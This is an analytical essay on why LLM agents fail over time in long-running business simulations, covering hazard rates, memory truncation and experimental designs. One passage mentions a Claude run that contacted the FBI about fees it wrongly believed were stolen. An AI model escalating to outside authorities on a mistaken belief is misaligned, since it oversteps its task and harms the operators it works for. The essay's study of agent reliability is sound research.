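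A larger memory could do harm because the prompt is longer or because mistakes stay in it for longer. For example, if GPT-4o mini wrongly decides that its supplier has cheated it, the accusation will leave a 10,000-token memory sooner than a 60,000-token one, and the agent can then check its inventory and find the goods. The smaller memory would help here by removing the mistake rather than by shortening the prompt, but comparing the two memory sizes can't separate these effects.

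It also contrasts with *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, in which cutting the context made agents worse. The results may differ because Mittal's agents had to carry forward the results of earlier operations and might be unable to reconstruct one they lost. An agent that runs a vending machine can look up its stock and bank balance and reread its emails, so forgetting harms it less, as long as it looks things up again.

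The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs. With the standard cap of 30,000 tokens, two of GPT-4o mini's five runs ended with a profit and three failed early. If each of the other caps also had five runs, chance could easily explain a moderate difference. Even if five of five runs succeeded with one cap and two of five with another, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.17. The comparison is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more runs and several models, but it does not establish that smaller memories are safer.

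### A test within runs

The logs of these runs contain much better evidence than the table. Vending-Bench is built on Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which says analysts can extract tables of messages and events from Inspect's logs. UK AISI's *inspect ai.event* also lists an event that records whether a message, time or token limit stopped a run, which would help identify the censored runs.

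Deliveries are the natural unit for a test, because every order gives the agent a new chance to make the same mistake. For each expected delivery, an analyst would record whether the agent tried to restock too early and, if so, whether it then checked again or went off on a tangent. The analyst would count the first tangent from which the agent never returns to selling as the failure, and date it to when the agent misread the delivery. The analyst would separately count early restocking attempts that the agent recovers from, which should provide many more observations than the final breakdowns.

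The analyst would then record the state of the run just before each delivery:

- the number of tokens of history in the prompt
- the number of tokens that the program has already dropped
- the number of messages so far
- the number of earlier mistakes and reminders still in the prompt
- the business's cash and stock

The explanations predict different patterns in the share of deliveries that agents misread.

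| Explanation | While the history is growing | After the history reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Longer prompts are riskier | Rises | Stays level |
| Agents need the old history | Stays level | Rises |
| Old mistakes in the prompt are harmful | Rises when mistakes accumulate | Falls if the mistakes drop out |
| Every delivery is equally risky | Stays level | Stays level |

The comparison should be between deliveries in the same run where possible, or at least between runs of the same model. Otherwise, long prompts would look safe because the weakest models would fail early, while their prompts were still short.

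Pace matters less in this test because the analyst measures tokens and messages directly instead of estimating them from days. For example, at message 411 of the Claude run that wrote to the FBI, the agent put the stolen fees at $24, which is 12 days' worth. If that was right, the agent was using more than 30 messages per day, and the model's average of 51 days to full memory is a poor guide to when memory filled in this run. The analyst could check the log to see whether the program had started dropping history before the agent misread its delivery.

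There might be too few existing runs to tell whether agents are more likely to fail once their memory is full. If Gemini 2.0 Pro had one run and the other eight models had five each, there are at most 41 failures to analyse, and fewer if some runs were still selling at the end. If 20 agents failed before their memory was full and 20 afterwards, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two hazards would run from about half the estimate to almost double it. Only a ratio of about 1.9 or more would be distinguishable from no difference. With five failures per model, separate estimates for each model would be too imprecise to use.

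New runs with randomly assigned caps would be more informative because they would separate the effect of truncation from the effect of the run's age. Andon Labs' successor benchmark, which lasts a full simulated year according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, also removes the advantage of using fewer messages per day.

A cheaper experiment would use the logs to continue the same run in different ways, as Anchan and Sen did. Researchers could take the prompt from the morning of a delivery and send it to the same model many times in each of three versions: one with the full history, one with only the most recent 10,000 tokens, and one at full length with the agent's earlier mistakes replaced by correct entries. They would compare how often the model tried to restock too early.

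## When later simulated businesses fail

After Vending-Bench, several research groups built longer business simulations with more runs and stronger models. Failures in them often cluster well after the start. This timing doesn't by itself show wear-out, because a simulated business goes through good and bad years and has limited money, and either can determine when it fails without any change in the agent.

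### A lender with three scheduled crises

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduced EnterpriseArena, a simulation in which an agent manages the finances of a consumer lending company for up to 132 months. The company starts with $15 million. Each month, the agent can make up to 20 requests for information and must then close the books, ask for outside capital or do nothing. Capital takes one to six months to arrive, and the run ends as soon as cash falls below zero.

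Across 11 models, 16% of runs survived all 132 months. If the risk of failure were constant, it would be 1 − 0.16^(1/132), or about 1.4% per month. But most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned from favourable to adverse. The economy follows the same path in every run, so the effect of an agent's age can't be separated from the effect of the economy.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Graphs*, ran four models 50 times each in the same simulator. They describe three crises that the agents are not told about in advance. Loan repayments drop from 98% to 90% at month 32, to 60% at month 59, and to 40% at month 112, when new capital also becomes very hard to raise. Han and colleagues instead describe a sequence of economic conditions taken from 2015 to 2025 data, so the two versions of the simulator may differ.

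Lu and colleagues report the share of runs that reached each crisis. If a share S₁ reaches the start of an interval and a share S₂ reaches the end n months later, the average monthly hazard is 1 − (S₂/S₁)^(1/n). For example, 78% of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs that reached month 32 also reached month 59, which implies a monthly hazard of 1 − 0.78^(1/27), or 0.92%.

| Model | Up to month 32 | Months 32–59 | Months 59–112 | Months 112–132 | Runs that survived |
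|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.92% | 0.76% | 0.83% | 44% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0% | 3.2% | 0.76% | 0.37% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | All runs failed | – | – | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with guidance | 0% | 2.3% | 0.30% | 1.5% | 34% |

None of the 200 unguided runs failed before month 32, and 19% survived to the end, at month 132. If the monthly risk of failure had been constant, with the same share surviving to the end, about 66 runs would have failed by month 32. However, the agents did not need to do anything well to get that far. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised no capital, yet all its runs reached the first crisis. They failed soon afterwards, at an average age of 33.6 months.

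This safe early period is enough to make a fitted Weibull curve look like wear-out. A maximum-likelihood fit to Claude Sonnet 4.6's results gives a shape k of almost 2, which would make the hazard at month 120 about twice the hazard at month 60. But the measured hazard hardly changes after month 32. The curve also predicts only about five failures between months 32 and 59, when there were 11.

Without guidance, the hazard for all four models was highest after the mildest crisis. If the crises were the only influence, it should have been highest after month 112, when conditions are worst. A likely reason is frailty, the variation among companies in how easily they fail. Runs in which the agent had not raised money mostly failed early, and the companies that reached month 112 tended to have larger reserves.

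In the last row of the table, a crisis produces a late rise in failures that could be mistaken for wear-out. Lu and colleagues gave the agent a flow chart of useful steps, which a second call to the model turned into advice. With this guidance, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hazard fell to 0.30% between months 59 and 112, then rose fivefold. The rise is based on ten failures, four before month 112 and six after, and it begins with the worst crisis in the simulation. We can't tell from these data whether the same agent would have coped better with that crisis at month 20.

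In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues had a program revise the flow chart over ten rounds, using records of successful and failed runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash survived 17 of 20 test runs with the revised chart, up from none. Under the revised chart, the model checks its cash and forecasts how long the money will last before deciding whether to raise more. The model, the length of the run and the crises stayed the same, so the length of the run did not make the original failures unavoidable.

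### Failing with a short history

EnterpriseArena also provides some evidence about context length. In Han and colleagues' version, the agent's history resets every month, and only its notes carry over. The agent sees the five latest notes and can search for the rest. The cluster of failures therefore can't be caused by history building up over 50 months, although the notes can preserve a mistaken belief.

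One GPT-5.4 run shows that an agent's behavior can change even though its history keeps resetting. In the first month, the agent made nine requests for information and correctly worked out that new lending could use up the company's cash. After a forecast showed cash growing, it decided it didn't need to raise money. It made only 11 more requests over the next 26 months. Near the end, it hardly checked anything and repeatedly relied on out-of-date figures. In month 58, it described cash as healthy at $6.3 million, but that was the previous month's balance. The actual balance was $0.55 million, and the company failed a month later.

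The agent became less careful as the run went on, and its old forecasts seem to have contributed, since it cited them as a reason not to check again. This fits the history hypothesis better than the context-length hypothesis. But the agent's carelessness doesn't fully explain when the company failed. The agent only waited throughout the run, during which the company almost ran out of money at month 34, recovered to about $15 million by month 52, and then ran out at month 59. An agent that always waited could have failed on the same date without becoming any less careful.

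The averages for other passive agents are consistent with these two danger points. GPT-5.4's runs lasted 43 months on average, with a spread of 14. Three runs that failed at month 33 and two at month 59 would average 43.4 months, with a standard deviation of 14.2. Llama 3.3 70B's runs averaged 38 months with a spread of 11, which is close to what four failures at month 33 and one at month 59 would give. Other combinations could produce the same figures, but the average age at failure can fall in a period when few runs fail.

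Han and colleagues also tested two finance professionals, who both survived the crises and reached month 132 after building up more than $150 million in cash. They closed the books almost every month. In the run that Han and colleagues describe, Qwen3.5-397B made forecast after forecast but didn't ask for capital until month 33, when it had $261,000 left. The money could not arrive in time, so the original mistake was not asking for it months earlier.

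### How long the starting money lasts

Even without scheduled crises, starting cash can delay failure long enough to make it look like wear-out. In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a supermarket for up to 180 days. The agent chooses suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and decides which products go on the shelves. The store starts with 30,000 in cash and pays 600 a day in rent.

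With no purchases and no sales, the cash would last 50 days. Zhang and colleagues' reference policy, a fixed set of rules for running the store, stops after ten consecutive days of negative funds. Under that rule, a store that did nothing would close at about day 60. Four of the seven models lasted between 58 and 73 days, close to what an idle store would manage. One of them, GLM-5.1, sold only about 7,000 items in 60 days, while GPT-5.5 sold 136,000 in 180 days. A low hazard before day 50 is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent was working, because the agent could have been failing from the first day.

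The reported survival times are also longer than is typical, because Zhang and colleagues report only each model's longest-surviving run, usually after trying three ways of setting up the agent. If every run had the same constant risk of failure and lasted 60 days on average, the longest of three would last 110 days on average, ignoring the 180-day limit.

Choosing the longest of three runs also makes a constant hazard appear to rise over time. The longest run fails early only if all three do, which is unlikely. In the same example, each run has a constant hazard of about 1.7% per day, but the hazard of the longest run is about 0.1% at day 10, 1.0% at day 60 and 1.6% at day 180.

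Two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached day 180 and so count as censored runs, but both had lost money by then. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's store was worth about 10,100, roughly a third of its starting cash. At the same average rate of loss, it would have been worth nothing in another three months. The reference policy finished with 131,500, but it could use information hidden from the agents, such as the true quality of each supplier.

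### Notes and the last 20 turns

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests memory more directly. An agent runs a start-up with $200,000 and eight employees for a simulated year, accepting contracts and assigning employees to them. About a third of clients are untrustworthy. Their contracts turn out to require at least three times the advertised work, so the agent nearly always misses the deadline. The agent has to identify these clients from its own failures.

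The program keeps only the last 20 turns of history, but it puts the agent's notes into the prompt at every turn. He and colleagues tested 12 models three times each, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. They report that note-taking was the strongest predictor of success. Their published averages support this. A model's final funds have a rank correlation of about 0.66 with how often it wrote notes, and about 0.32 with how often it inspected contracts before accepting them.

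These correlations compare whole models, so they may only show that better models take more notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes almost as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but went bankrupt in two of its three runs, while Opus never did. In one run, Sonnet wrote at turn 7 that it should take one contract at a time, then accepted four at turn 8. The note was still in its prompt, so lost history cannot explain the mistake. Grok 4.20 also noted that it had only a month's money left, then accepted a contract from a client whose contracts it had never completed successfully.

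He and colleagues also gave four models between 20 and 50 turns of history. GPT-5.4 earned the most with 20 turns and the other three with 30, and all four earned less with more history than that. GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds were 123% higher with 30 turns than with 20. Similarly, in the original Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. But each model had only three runs per setting, and the study measured final funds, not when runs failed.

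The business also changes as it ages. Employees get a raise after every contract they complete, so wages grow even if the quality of the agent's decisions stays the same. Contracts with higher rewards can also be harder, and He and colleagues attribute nine late failures in Opus's weakest run to such contracts. Based on the pay ranges in the published settings, the starting money would cover a little over four months of wages with no income, so early mistakes can again take months to cause bankruptcy.

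### When most runs survive

Models closer to the late-2026 frontier seem to go bankrupt less often. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, with five runs each. An agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online stores for a simulated year. Only four of the 18 models went bankrupt in any run. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of ¥1.43 million, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, averaged ¥416,000.

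This is not a controlled comparison with the other simulations, which differ in difficulty as well as in how they manage history.

| Simulation | Length of a full run | What the agent keeps | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseArena, Han and colleagues | 132 months | Notes only, after each month | 84% of runs |
| RetailBench | 180 days | Notes between days | Five of seven models' best runs |
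| YC-Bench | One year | The last 20 turns and its notes | 14 of 36 runs |
| E-Commerce Bench | One year | Recent history and up to 20 notes | Some runs of four of the 18 models |

Bankruptcy in E-Commerce Bench requires ten consecutive days with a negative bank balance. Customers' payments take more than a week to clear, and the agent must then transfer the money to its bank account. An agent can therefore go bankrupt while selling at a profit because it did not make the transfer. A study of whether agents fail more often the longer they run should count these bankruptcies separately from those caused by bad purchases, since the cause and the delay before failure differ.

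Fourteen models had no bankruptcies, but each had only five runs, which is consistent, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate as high as 45% per year. Pooling the 14 models gives no failures in 70 runs and an upper limit of about 4%, but only if they all have the same failure rate. Neither calculation shows whether the remaining risk comes early or late. The other four models each failed in some but not all of their runs, so there were between 4 and 16 bankruptcies in total. That is too few to estimate a Weibull shape parameter precisely, even if all the agents were alike.

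However, researchers can measure decline without waiting for bankruptcy. Agents in E-Commerce Bench often buy the same product from the same supplier many times, and the supplier's minimum price stays fixed. The agent therefore faces nearly the same task early and late in a run, unlike in METR's mixture of short and long tasks. Fan and colleagues compared the price of each repeat purchase with the best price the agent had already obtained, then shuffled the prices to test whether their order mattered. Across 8,647 repeat purchases from honest suppliers, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting better prices as the year went on.

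An agent can fail to improve without getting worse, but one agent that Fan and colleagues describe did get worse. It obtained several prices near the supplier's minimum, then paid more and never got the lower price again. Some variation is due to chance, because the supplier's opening offer changes each time. The analysis also leaves out runs that ended early, where a decline might have been worst.

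The way this simulation trims history would also help separate age from context fill. When the prompt reaches 120,000 tokens, the program drops about 60,000 tokens, oldest first. This happened 1,495 times in the 90 runs, or about 17 times per run, so the same agent has short and long prompts at many different ages. A regression could compare the price the agent pays just before and just after a drop, when its age has hardly changed, but it would also need to account for whether the drop removed a useful price from the history.

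### Separating the agent from the calendar

If every run meets the same crisis at the same age, researchers can't tell from ordinary logs whether a business failed because of the crisis or because the agent had been running for so long. To help separate the two, they could move the crises, start agents partway through the calendar, or give an old business to a fresh agent.

| Experiment | If outside events are the cause | If the state of the business is the cause | If the agent's accumulated history is the cause |
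|---|---|---|---|
| Move a crisis to a later month | Failures move with it | Failures stay near the date when money runs low | Failures stay at about the same agent age |
| Start a fresh agent and a new business just before a crisis | Failures come early in the run | Few early failures | Few early failures |
| Give an old business to a fresh agent | Risk stays the same | Risk stays the same | Risk falls |

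Moving a crisis to another date is easy to program, but the results are hard to interpret because the company will have a different amount of cash when the crisis comes. In EnterpriseArena, a company that takes no action gains cash at first and then loses it. Researchers should therefore set the same cash, debts and loans at the start of the crisis, or at least compare companies with similar accounts. They could also assign crisis dates at random, which would let a hazard regression include both the agent's age and the number of months since the last crisis.

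Starting a fresh agent with a new company midway through the simulation separates the effect of outside events from the other two explanations. If such an agent is much more likely to fail when it starts at month 55 than at month 5, the agent's age cannot be the reason. But this experiment cannot show whether an old agent would do even worse.

The handover is the most direct test of whether an agent gets worse the longer it runs. Researchers would save the complete state of a business at, say, month 50, then continue from the same date and accounts many times with the original agent and many times with a fresh copy of the same model. A fresh copy without notes might do worse because it doesn't know which suppliers or clients to avoid, which would hide any benefit of losing the old history. Some copies should therefore receive the original agent's notes and others a corrected version. If only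 the corrected notes helped, the problem would be errors in the notes rather than the length of the history.

The fresh agent should also take over without being told that this is a new start. GPT-5.4 examined its company carefully in the first month of its EnterpriseArena run but rarely did so later, so an instruction announcing a new start could improve the fresh agent's performance by prompting another careful check. Giving some of the original agents the same instruction would show whether the check alone is enough to improve performance.

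Repeatable simulations make these comparisons easier. In E-Commerce Bench, identical actions produce identical sales, and a fixed program decides which prices suppliers accept. Fan and colleagues note that language models play the suppliers in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, so two copies of an agent could be offered different prices by chance. Even in a repeatable simulation, comparing an original agent with a fresh one would take many runs. If the original had a 30% chance of failing within the next simulated year and the fresh one had a 15% chance, detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 120 continuations of each.
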